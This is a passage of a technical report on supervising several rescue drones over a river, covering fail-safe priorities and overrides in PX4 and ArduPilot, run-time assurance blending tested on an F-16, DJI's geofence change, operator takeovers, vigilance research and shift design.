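When several faults occur together and their fail-safes specify different responses, PX4 carries out the most severe one. In order of increasing severity, the responses are no action, warn, hold, return, land, stop the motors and terminate the flight. For example, if a drone is set to return when it loses contact with the hand controller and to land when it loses contact with the ground station, it lands when it loses both. Flight termination shuts down the flight controls and moves the outputs to preset positions, which can release a parachute.

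The order reflects how much of the flight the drone gives up, which does not always match how much harm results. Landing is cautious over a field, but it destroys the drone over the river and could injure the crew over the rescue boat. A team searching a river would do better to choose responses that account for the water, for instance by reserving "land" for when the drone has too little battery to reach the bank.

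Losing one ground station can also make all four river drones return at once. If they head for the same launch point at the same height, they could collide, even though returning is safe for each drone on its own. Giving each drone its own return height before take-off would remove most of this danger.

Operators may not know which fail-safe takes priority. Mark, a hobbyist who asked for help on the DIY Drones forum, had expected his aircraft to glide when it lost its radio link. It kept its throttle up instead, and he guessed that the geofence had taken priority over the link fail-safe. He called it "a very confusing experience" and wrote that he had never seen a hierarchy of fail-safes. PX4 now publishes one, and its *Failsafe Simulation* runs the autopilot's own fail-safe code in a web browser, so a crew can test a lost link and a low battery together before the flight. During the flight,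 the operator's screen still has to show which fault the drone is responding to.

### Taking back control

The operator can override most of these fail-safes, but the autonomous software cannot. According to ArduPilot's *Failsafe* page, when a fail-safe for a lost radio, low battery, lost ground station or lost terrain data changes the flight mode, the drone generally stays in the new mode until the pilot selects another.

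A recovered link therefore doesn't end the return. Suppose a drone is hovering in ArduPilot's "loiter" mode when its link fails, and it starts flying home. If the link comes back, the drone keeps returning even though the pilot's switch is still set to "loiter". To resume the hover, the pilot has to move the switch to another position and back.

This is a typical case of mode confusion, in which the operator believes the drone is in one mode when it is in another. Staying in the return mode after the fault has cleared is the better rule, provided the screen shows the drone's actual mode and not just the last one selected. In the ArduPilot forum discussion *Expected mode after failsafe recovery?*, one user argued that the autopilot should instead always apply the switch's current position. That rule would be easier to remember, but a drone at the edge of radio range would turn for home, regain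 its link, fly back out and lose it again.

PX4 uses a compromise when a drone's satellite receivers fail. If the receivers recover during the initial hold, the drone resumes its mission. Once a return or landing has started, the drone continues it even if the receivers recover. This makes the drone easier for the operator to predict, because it can go back to its mission only during the hold.

Cancelling a fail-safe may also disable it. If the operator cancels ArduPilot's low-battery return, that fail-safe will not trigger again until the autopilot restarts. Without a second threshold, the drone could fly until its battery is empty. An operator with three other drones to watch could easily forget that this one has lost its protection. The second threshold should therefore be standard, and the screen should mark any drone whose fail-safe the operator has cancelled.

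Geofences once had a similar gap. In *geo fence back in for arducopter* (Robustini and Mackay, 2013), an exchange between ArduPilot developers, Randy Mackay explained that a pilot could regain control after a breach by switching modes. The fence would not act again unless the drone came back inside and crossed it a second time, so a confused pilot could let the drone get away. ArduPilot now creates a backup fence 20 metres beyond each fence the drone crosses.

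The backup fences protect a confused pilot but can surprise one who has good reasons to leave. A drone flying at 12 metres per second covers 20 metres in 1.7 seconds, and it may reach the next fence sooner because the autopilot measures from the old fence, not from where the pilot took over. ArduPilot's *Cylindrical Fence* page advises anyone who wants to override the fence to be ready to switch modes twice, or to set up a switch that disables all fences. A pilot who did not know that a second mode change might be needed could easily think the first override had failed.

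### When a lock does harm

A geofence that triggers repeatedly can make a drone nearly impossible to control. In the forum thread *How is a vehicle supposed to land with a geo fencing floor*, a pilot described a fence with a minimum height. Each time he took over and tried to land, the drone dropped below that height, and the autopilot sent it back up to return home. According to ArduPilot, the minimum height now switches off automatically in landing modes. A pilot who tries to land by hand in another mode could presumably still trigger the fence.

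A response to one fault can also interrupt the response to another. A second thread, *GCS Failsafe preventing emergency copter landing*, concerns a drone that was already making an emergency landing when the lost-link fail-safe took over. One participant asked for a big red button that would override everything and land at once. ArduPilot now has an option to continue any landing that has begun. This option is worth having because a locked fail-safe designed for one fault alone can't allow for the drone's response to another.

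A locked low-battery return can cause harm even when it works as intended. If a drone tracking a swimmer turns back before a replacement arrives, the current may carry the swimmer out of sight. Agrawal and colleagues describe an exception for the Navy's floating drones, in which the return switches off automatically when a drone has found someone and no other drone or rescue unit is near. The operator can switch it back on and save the drone while the battery still has enough charge to get home.

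The drones over the river cannot float, so staying until the battery dies would lose both the aircraft and the sighting. A better lock would have two stages, each triggered by a battery level. At the first, Drone 1 would call for a replacement and stay, unless the operator ordered it home. At the second, with just enough charge to reach the bank, it would land there, and nobody could postpone the landing. This would let the operator give up the flight home to watch the swimmer for longer, without the risk that a forgotten drone would run out of power and fall on the swimmer.

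The return path can be dangerous too. ArduPilot normally flies the drone straight towards home unless someone has enabled path planning, so the drone could enter a forbidden area or hit the canyon wall at a bend in the river. PX4 can plan a return around areas marked in its geofence, which helps with a canyon wall marked in advance but not with a crane that went up after the morning's check. A high return altitude avoids most obstacles, but a drone under trees or a bridge cannot climb straight up.

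False triggers make all these problems worse. In 2014 ArduPilot's developers discussed a fail-safe that would act whenever a drone lost contact with its ground station for more than five seconds. Mackay (2014), in *Copter GCS failsafe*, worried that it would cause unexpected returns and landings, because someone might just have disconnected the telemetry. He asked whether a telemetry link should count as critical when the pilot was not using it to fly. It often should not if the pilot has a hand controller, but it must if an operator is supervising four drones through one ground station, because every veto travels over that link.

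### Run-time assurance

The fail-safes above react to faults. Run-time assurance also guards against bad commands from a controller that is working. The idea is to let complicated software fly the drone, because it performs well, while simpler software watches for danger. ASTM describes this arrangement in a standard practice, F3269. It works in four steps:

1. The complex controller, perhaps a neural network or a language model, proposes a command.
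2. A monitor predicts whether the drone is about to reach a limit.
3. If the drone is well within its limits, the command passes unchanged.
4. If it is too close, a simple backup controller takes over and brings the drone to a safe condition.

Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between them, which is much easier than proving that a neural network will never give a dangerous command. But the monitor can enforce only the limits that someone has written down, so it can keep Drone 3 from hitting the canyon wall but cannot stop it from searching the wrong bank.

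The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. A drone that must stay 10 metres from a wall and needs 20 metres to stop has to start braking 30 metres away, although it has not yet broken any limit. For an aircraft that cannot hover, the monitor has to predict a whole escape manoeuvre.

A sudden switch to the backup is disruptive, and can end a task that needed only a small correction. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes a method called Guardrails that blends the two commands instead:

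command = (1 − λ) × requested command + λ × backup command.

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a safety margin, h, according to

λ = e^(−β × max(0, h)).

To find h, the software simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and takes the smallest margin to any limit along the way. It also checks that the manoeuvre ends in a safe condition. The constant β sets how late and how sharply the backup comes in.

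Suppose the operator tells a drone to fly towards the canyon wall at 6 metres per second, the backup is to stop, and β is 0.1 per metre (all illustrative). If immediate braking would leave 40 metres to spare, the blended command is 5.9 metres per second. It falls to 3.8 with 10 metres to spare and 2.4 with 5 metres. With nothing to spare, the drone gets only the backup command.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the blend keeps the aircraft within its safe region whatever the pilot asks for. The proof assumes that the mathematical model matches the aircraft and that the backup works. The model treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind.

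### The F-16 flights

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails in September 2024 on the VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A pilot on board tried to break the limits in 14 scenarios over five flights. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

In the altitude test, the software had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet (about 5,700 and 6,900 metres). The pilot pushed against the ceiling and then the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When he turned away from a limit, λ dropped quickly and the aircraft followed his commands again.

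In the geofence test, the aircraft approached the boundary head-on, and the software banked it until it flew alongside. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the forbidden side, but λ stayed close to 1 and the aircraft kept to its line. Later tests combined the fence with the altitude floor and a limit on g-force, the load the pilot feels in a turn or pull-up.

The software never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured load briefly exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g. The researchers had limited only the command, assuming the aircraft would approach the commanded value without passing it, but the real control system was more complicated. They suggest setting the commanded limit slightly lower or using a better model of the controls.

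These overshoots were small, and the pilot had commanded far more, but they show where a proof of safety can fail. A drone could have the same problem if its motors respond more slowly in the cold or the float makes it heavier, so its designer should leave a margin.

The aircraft bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them, as control passed back and forth between him and the backup. A stronger backup would have reduced the movement but taken more control away from the pilot. The software also began to intervene well above the altitude floor, at heights where the pilot could still have flown freely.

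Singletary and colleagues report success in every test. The flights are good evidence that blending can work on a fast, full-sized aircraft while the pilot is trying to defeat it, but much weaker evidence about rare failures, which 14 scenarios with known limits cannot reveal. Singletary also heads 3Laws, a company that develops safety software of this kind for robots, so independent tests would be useful.

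Unlike a pilot on board, a remote operator cannot feel the aircraft resist and would see only that Drone 3 was moving more slowly than ordered. Blending therefore creates a distinct kind of mode confusion, since the drone is in neither the operator's mode nor the backup's. As with any command that the software shortens, the screen needs to show the reason. With blending, it also needs to show how much of the command the drone is carrying out.

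### A lock that the pilot can override

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If the path hits the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Singletary and colleagues note that flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 deaths, and that hard turns can make pilots black out or lose their bearings.

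The pilot can override the recovery, for example when they know that the terrain data are wrong. The override does little to weaken protection in the most important case, when the pilot is unconscious, because the aircraft then recovers without any input. This resembles a veto arrangement in which the safe action goes ahead unless someone objects.

An override does not help much if the system keeps interfering with normal flying. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would soon turn off a system that pulled them up from every valley. The designers therefore made avoiding nuisance recoveries a separate requirement and put it ahead of preventing every possible crash. A recovery is a nuisance if it begins while an alert pilot would still have pulled up in time, so the system has to wait until almost the last moment and then pull up hard.

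The early interventions near the altitude floor in the Guardrails flights might count as nuisances by that criterion, although they were much gentler. Intervening earlier leaves more room for error, but it also interrupts the pilot sooner and may annoy people into disabling the system.

For a drone supervised from the ground, the criterion permits much earlier action. An operator who is not busy needs about 20 seconds to respond. If Drone 3 is ten seconds from the wall and the operator is looking at another drone, the software can brake early and gently because the operator could not have responded in time. But an operator who is deliberately bringing the drone close to the wall to look under a branch might reasonably ask for a later limit on that drone for the next minute.

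### Workload

There is little evidence on how locks affect the operator. Singletary and colleagues recorded the aircraft's movements and the commands, and used pilots' comments to tune the backup manoeuvre, but did not report workload ratings or response times. The PX4 and ArduPilot manuals specify what a drone will do and contain no trials with operators. The likely effects have to be inferred from other evidence.

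A lock should reduce the operator's workload if it handles problems that would otherwise become calls. If locks handled a quarter of the calls from the four river drones, the mean wait in the earlier queue model would halve, just as it would if one drone were removed. But if the operator had to check each drone after its lock acted, and each check took as long as the original call, neither the workload nor the wait would fall.

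PX4 can be set so that a drone that loses its hand controller during manual flight hovers without announcing a fail-safe. PX4's documentation suggests this option for operating several drones from one ground station. It reduces alarms, but a drone hovering without one may go unnoticed for a long time, the kind of delay that dominated Cummings and Mitchell's results. A notice that starts quietly and becomes more prominent would probably work better here.

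Locks may also lead operators to watch drones less closely. Operators check the raw readings less when they rely on an alert system, and those who trust a geofence may similarly stop checking how close a drone is to the boundary. That frees time for other drones as long as the fence works. ArduPilot's fence, however, switches off if the drone loses satellite positioning and its position estimate fails. In an autonomous mode the drone then lands, but a pilot flying by hand has to watch the boundary again, using a map that has become unreliable.

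### DJI turns a lock into a warning

In January 2025 the Chinese manufacturer DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States. Until then, its drones had refused to fly in certain areas, such as near major airports, unless the operator had obtained permission to unlock them. Now, in much the same areas, the app shows a warning that the operator can dismiss.

DJI argued that the operator bears final responsibility for a flight, and that its maps should match the FAA's. It had introduced the enforced zones voluntarily, when there were few rules for small drones. The FAA now requires most drones to broadcast their identity, which makes it easier to trace someone who ignores the rules. Enforced zones also hindered legitimate flights. A rescue team called to a river beside an airport might have permission from air traffic control and still have to wait for DJI to unlock the team's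 drones.

Critics included Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, who argued that automatic geofencing had contributed a good deal to aviation safety. Many drone buyers have never read the rules, and a lock protects airliners from them even if they don't read the warning. If a drone hits an aircraft, tracing the operator afterwards doesn't undo the damage.

The benefit of a lock over a warning depends largely on who would fly near an airport without the lock. People who don't know the rules may turn back when they see a warning, although some will dismiss it. People who know the rules and don't care will ignore it. A lock stops both groups, except for those determined enough to disable it or buy another drone. If 1,000 people tried to take off near runways without permission and 90% heeded the warning, 100 flights would go ahead that the lock would have prevented. These figures are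 hypothetical, but DJI could calculate the real ones from its records of how many operators take off after seeing a warning.

Counting drone sightings near airports before and after the change would be less informative. Pilots who report a drone can rarely identify its make, some of the objects they report are not drones, and the number of drones in use changes.

Instead of applying one rule to every zone, DJI could have kept the lock for the approaches to busy runways, where a mistake could bring down an airliner, and used warnings elsewhere. Public safety agencies could have held codes that unlocked a drone immediately and left a record. The lock would then have delayed a rescue team by a few seconds while still preventing a tourist with a new drone from taking off beside a runway.

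## Noticing, understanding and taking over

Sometimes a drone's automatic protections fail and only the operator can prevent an accident. In one recording that Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed participants, a drone reported that its return to launch had failed and that it needed human control to avoid a crash. In such cases, the operator has to switch from monitoring the drone to commanding it, which is known as a takeover. The takeover starts when the operator notices the problem and ends when the drone is responding as intended.

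### From first notice to stable command

Suppose this happens to Drone 3 while the operator is looking at Drone 1's pictures. The operator has to go through six steps:

1. Detect that something is wrong.
2. Find Drone 3 on the map, in the video panel and in the controls.
3. Rebuild the picture: where Drone 3 is, where it is heading, what is nearby and what has failed.
4. Choose what to do, such as landing on the bank.
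5. Give the command.
6. Confirm that Drone 3 is carrying it out.

A veto involves similar steps, which took 20 seconds in the earlier time budget. A takeover will often take longer because the operator has to replace the drone's plan, not just stop it. If the first command is wrong, choosing and sending another adds at least 5 seconds by the same figures.

The interface can shorten step 2 more than the other steps, because the software has already identified which drone is in trouble. Tapping the alert could open Drone 3's video, centre the map on the drone and select it for commands. Without such help, people lose time matching one part of the screen to another. One of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's crowd workers described looking back and forth between two windows to work out which colour belonged to which drone.

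The interface can also offer a few safe commands as single buttons, which shortens steps 4 and 5. Step 3 is harder to speed up. A recent picture and a short track help, but the operator still has to make sense of them. When the crowd workers described their difficulties, 22 comments were about things happening too fast and 15 were about recognizing objects in the video. The National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018) also reports that poor visual imagery is a problem for remote operators, and that multiple cameras and a wider field of view have helped. With four drones, though, each extra camera gives the operator another picture to check.

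### What researchers have timed

Much of the research on takeovers concerns cars. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which vibrating seats shortened drivers' reactions to a takeover request. These reaction times don't apply well to drones. A driver is sitting in the only vehicle that could need help, can feel it move and can see the road. A pilot in a cockpit has most of the same advantages. The operator of four drones first has to find the one that needs help, and then understand its surroundings through a camera.

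Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that step 3 is harder for drones. With only screens to go on, participants rated their awareness at 21.3 on average when monitoring a car and 16.0 when monitoring a drone. They also rated the drone task as more work. But the drone scene was more complicated by design, because other vehicles could approach the drone from 14 positions on three levels and the car from eight positions on one level. Participants did not have to take control of either vehicle.

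The drone simulations described earlier timed parts of a takeover, but none measured the whole sequence up to stable command. Military operators noticed most faults within about five seconds on a good display, and people supervising four armed drones corrected a drifting one in about 9 to 12 seconds. The simulations kept participants fairly busy, so someone who has been watching an uneventful flight for two hours would probably take longer.

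### Why performance falls when nothing happens

Vigilance is a person's readiness to notice small changes that come at unpredictable times. It tends to decline the longer someone keeps watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues quote a Predator pilot who described "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake until someone walks out".

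*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) contrasts two views of why people's vigilance declines over time. Hancock blames the displays in typical laboratory experiments, which bore people and give them little sense of control. Real workplaces may not have this problem. Warm and his colleagues argue that automation makes the decline more likely however good the display is, because people who were controlling something now only monitor it. A better screen could prevent much of the decline if Hancock is right, but designers have to change the job itself if Warm is.

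Researchers also disagree about whether watching is restful. Some attribute the vigilance decrement to low arousal, but Mkrtchyan and colleagues cite later work by Warm and others which found that vigilance tasks can be demanding. An under-stimulated operator might benefit from something to do, while one worn out by watching needs a break.

Complacency is a separate problem, in which operators check less because the system has usually been right. Even a well-rested operator can be complacent from the first minute. This is partly reasonable. If a drone gets one decision in 20 wrong, an operator who checks them all will regularly find mistakes. If it gets one in 2,000 wrong, the operator may check for weeks without finding any, and will probably start to check less. More reliable software can therefore make the operator more likely to miss each remaining error.

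Loss of practice mainly slows the later steps of a takeover. An operator who supervises drones for ten hours a month and has to take over once every 100 hours (both figures are illustrative) will do so about once a year. That is not often enough to stay quick at it, especially if the takeover involves flying by hand.

### Four hours with little to do

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio et al., 2013) studied what people do when supervision is dull. Each session lasted four hours, and the system needed the participant's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis that Cummings supervised, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

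Hart tested 39 people in groups of three but had complete data for only 30, because software failures spoiled the rest. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. There were only four targets, and each hour a new one could be found. A vehicle needed almost an hour to cross the map. Participants could read, use their phones, browse the internet and talk to each other.

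Hart used video recordings to sort participants' time into three states. Attention was "directed" when a person was only watching or using the interface, "divided" when they watched it while doing something else, such as eating, and "distracted" when they were not attending to it. On average, participants spent 34% of their time in directed attention, 22% in divided attention and 44% distracted. Directed attention declined over the session, although the difference between the third and fourth hours was not significant.

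Participants also did more than the mission required. It needed them to be busy for less than 2% of the time, but they were busy for 11.4%, mostly because they ordered extra searches and new plans. Those who ordered more of these found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles tracked known targets less well, probably because the participants kept interrupting software that tracked them better on its own.

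The best performer was attentive for most of the session, but according to Cummings and colleagues, the second-best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the time. He looked back at the screen periodically, often enough to help the software when needed. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the session. Mkrtchyan and colleagues, from the same laboratory, put the second-best performer's distraction at about 45%, so the share is uncertain.

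Across all 30 people, those who showed more directed attention tended to perform better, but the correlation was modest (0.37, p = 0.056). The case for periodic switching rests largely on one person the researchers picked out after seeing the results. Cummings and colleagues also report that reaction times generally decreased over the four hours. Taken literally, this means people answered the system's prompts faster while watching less, perhaps because they had learned the task.

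Periodic switching is still plausible, because the length of each absence can matter more than the total. In the float delivery, the operator has to start on a veto within 70 seconds. An operator who looks at the screen for 10 seconds in every minute is distracted 83% of the time but never looks away for more than 50 seconds, and so checks every delivery in time. An operator who watches for 40 minutes and then leaves for 20 is distracted only a third of the time but would be too late for about 31% of deliveries, assuming that deliveries start at random moments and that no alert calls the operator back.

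Events in the experiment moved so slowly that a minute's delay did little harm. During a search over a river, short glances could be enough to spot an announced delivery but not to recognize that a drone is gradually searching the wrong area. The result is better evidence for allowing brief, regular breaks in attention than for letting operators read a book.

### What the operator needs to know about why the drone acted

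An explanation such as "drone slowed down because of mist" can speed up step 3. But every detail on the screen also takes up some of the operator's attention.

In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study, crowd workers were more likely to understand two simultaneous events from short labels than from detailed explanations. With detailed explanations, only 25% recognized that a drone had switched from searching to tracking. Median workload ratings were 66 and 72.5 for the two recordings with a single event, and about 85 for the two with simultaneous reports, one of which was false.

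An operator can also understand what a drone is doing without realizing that it has made a mistake. When a drone mistook an object for a person, 87.5% of the crowd workers knew how it had responded, but most of the experienced participants believed the false sighting.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore recommend giving the fullest explanation to actions that are uncertain and could jeopardize the mission, along with evidence that lets the operator check them. They accept that operators may then miss some routine actions. They also suggest limiting explanations to four pieces of information, because participants correctly reported about four details on average. For a float delivery, these might be the picture, the software's confidence, the planned drop and the time remaining. The limit is only a rough guide, because it is based on what people remembered from a recording, not what they could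 use while supervising.

The study's findings on takeovers were somewhat encouraging. When the drone with the failed return needed help, the screen showed a blinking controller icon and the words "Needs Human Control". Six of the seven experienced participants noticed the failure and said they would have taken over. This suggests that the request was noticeable, but the participants had no controls, so the study did not measure how quickly or how well they would have flown the drone.

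### What emergency crews ask for

*Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) draws on earlier design work and prototype tests with Danish and Spanish emergency services, and on sessions with security staff at a power plant. These practitioners wanted drones that could work without constant attention, but they resisted behaviour they could not explain, constrain or override. These wishes conflict because an operator who has not been paying attention needs more explanation when something goes wrong.

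The researchers' prototype uses five software agents based on a large language model. One breaks the operator's instruction into smaller tasks, and others handle schedules, locations and the drones' movements. The fifth writes a short summary after each command. The operator has to confirm a preview of any movement before the drones carry it out, so by the definitions used here the operator is in the loop for movement. This confirmation step avoids many sudden takeovers but brings back the delay of waiting for approval.

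Merritt and colleagues propose testing such systems for situation awareness, well-placed trust and the effort of coordination, as well as task success. Their paper presents a position and a design, but no data on how well operators supervised the drones. It is good evidence of what these crews want, but it can't show that the prototype provides it.

### How the interaction fails

Vierhauser, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems* (small uncrewed aircraft systems), offer a systematic way to find out before a flight how interactions between people and drones could fail. They start from a hazard, identify where a person interacts with the system, and then arrange the possible causes of failure and ways to prevent them in a tree. They compared their trees with reported incidents and asked six experts to apply them to scenarios of their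 own. They concluded that the trees covered a wide variety of uses and helped people think about safety. However, the trees can't show how often a failure happens, and six experts is a small sample.

Applied to the river search, this way of thinking turns up failures such as these:

- Before take-off, the operator forgets to choose what a drone should do if it crosses its geofence.
- While monitoring, the operator accepts a false sighting or overlooks a change of mode.
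- During a takeover, the operator looks at Drone 3's pictures but commands Drone 2.
- After giving a command, the operator turns to another drone without confirming that the first has obeyed.
- At a change of shift, each operator believes that the other is watching.

*HIFuzz* (2023), a paper on testing how people interact with small drones, describes a real incident that began with the first of these failures. The remote pilot, who normally only supervised, had not set suitable responses for a geofence breach and had the throttle in the wrong position. On many drones the throttle stick has little effect during autonomous flight until a mode change gives the sticks control, so a wrong throttle position can go unnoticed until the pilot takes over. After the drone crossed the geofence, the pilot lost track of its path and did not act in time when it began to fly off course.

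The late reaction was therefore only the last of several failures. Software could have blocked takeoff until someone had set the geofence response, and it could have warned the pilot about the throttle before switching control to the sticks. Either change would probably be more dependable than telling pilots to react faster.

*HIFuzz* cites earlier studies in which human error contributed to 65% to 85% of accidents in several fields, but warns against simply blaming the operator. Field data also support caution. In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres counted 51 human errors in 34 drone missions after Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022. None directly caused an aircraft to fail, although human error caused four failures of other kinds.

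If 51 errors fell at random among 34 missions, about 78% of the missions would contain at least one, so an investigator would usually find an error whether or not the mission had ended in an accident. This doesn't refute the higher figures, because accident investigators try to count only the errors that contributed to the accident, and the fields and definitions differ. But to find out which errors matter, researchers also have to study flights that ended without an accident.

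### Keeping the operator ready

**Shift length.** Hart's results suggest that attention declines well before the end of a four-hour session, so shorter turns at the screen are a sensible precaution. They don't establish the best length, because nobody in the experiment worked a shorter shift. *Building Safer Drone Operations* (Ley and Carnaroli, 2026), a trade article, reports that some drone companies already limit shifts and rotate crews, and that one power-line inspection company reduced fatigue-related risk events by 20%. That figure is second-hand, and the company introduced schedule tracking, monitoring and training together, so it is weak evidence about shift length alone.

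Regulators leave much of the judgement about operators' fitness to drone companies. DRONELIFE (2026) points out that SORA, a risk assessment method for drone flights, sets no standard for human performance. In Europe, member states and drone companies largely decide what counts as a fit operator. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority promotes IMSAFE, a checklist pilots use to assess their own illness, medication, stress, alcohol, fatigue and food. It may keep an exhausted pilot from starting a shift, but it can't detect boredom that sets in hours later.

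**Handover briefings.** Shorter shifts mean more handovers, and each new operator has to learn the state of all four drones at once. Merritt and colleagues, who are planning drones that guard infrastructure around the clock, want users to be able to see what the system has been doing, why exceptions occurred and what remains unresolved. Over the river, the outgoing operator should also mention any changed permissions and cancelled fail-safes, which may not show on a map where all four drones look normal. There is little direct evidence for briefings here, but a two-minute briefing every half hour would take only about 7% of each operator's time.

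Ley and Carnaroli recommend regular flights under manual control. This is reasonable and fits the British accident investigators' concern about pilots who seldom fly by hand. However, a pilot who knows that a manual flight is coming practises only the later steps of a takeover. An unannounced failure in a simulator would also give practice in noticing the problem, finding the drone and working out its situation. The sources on drones offer little evidence for either kind of practice, so a team should time its own takeovers before and after training.

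Mkrtchyan and colleagues played chimes through headphones, at a rate that rose and fell over the session, to make people switch attention as the second-best performer had done. Nine people each completed two four-hour sessions, one with the chimes and one without. Performance looked slightly worse with the chimes, but the difference was not significant. Some participants found it confusing to be prompted to pay attention when they already were.

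These participants were distracted only 12% of the time, so the chimes had little to improve. The most distracted participant seemed to follow the chimes, and he scored above the group's average with them and below it without them. But his own score was lower with the chimes than without, possibly because that was his first session. The experiment is too small to rule out a benefit for easily distracted people, but it gives no good reason to play chimes to everyone.

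**A second operator.** If one operator misses 20% of problems and two operators miss them independently, both will miss only 4%. Even if having a colleague makes each of them twice as likely to miss a problem, the figure rises only to 16%. These figures assume independence, but two people who watch the same screen and rely on the same alert will often miss the same things. Operators in the same room can also distract each other. Hart's participants, who shared a room but worked on separate missions, spent 9% of their time distracted by each other. A second operator is therefore most useful with a separate job, such as checking the drones that have not raised an alert.

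Shorter shifts with a proper handover seem the best of these measures to start with. The evidence for them is indirect, but they are unlikely to make a takeover worse if the outgoing operator stays until the new one can describe what each drone is doing.

### The cost of keeping people engaged

Keeping an operator engaged adds workload, which slows an operator who is already busy. In the earlier queue model, if the ground station adds one 40-second exercise every ten minutes during the river search, the operator's utilisation rises from 67% to 73% and the average wait for a call rises from 80 to 110 seconds. On a quiet patrol that keeps the operator busy only 5% of the time, the same exercise raises the average wait from about 2 seconds to 5.

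Extra tasks therefore make sense only on quiet missions, or in the quiet parts of busy ones. Ley and Carnaroli describe research on systems that adjust to the operator's condition and take over more routine monitoring when the operator is tired. This reduces the workload, but a tired operator then knows less about the drones and might be slower to take control soon afterwards. Such a system should also prompt someone to relieve the operator.

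An operator can also be busy with one task and unaware of the rest. In Hart's experiment, people who interacted more with the system gave less accurate answers to questions about the mission. An unrelated puzzle might keep an operator awake without helping them to take over Drone 3. It is better to give them useful work, such as comparing each drone's view with the map or marking tree roots and strainers for the next pass. The operator can drop this work the moment an alert sounds, so it adds almost no delay, and they will have looked at Drone 3's stretch of river before having to take over.
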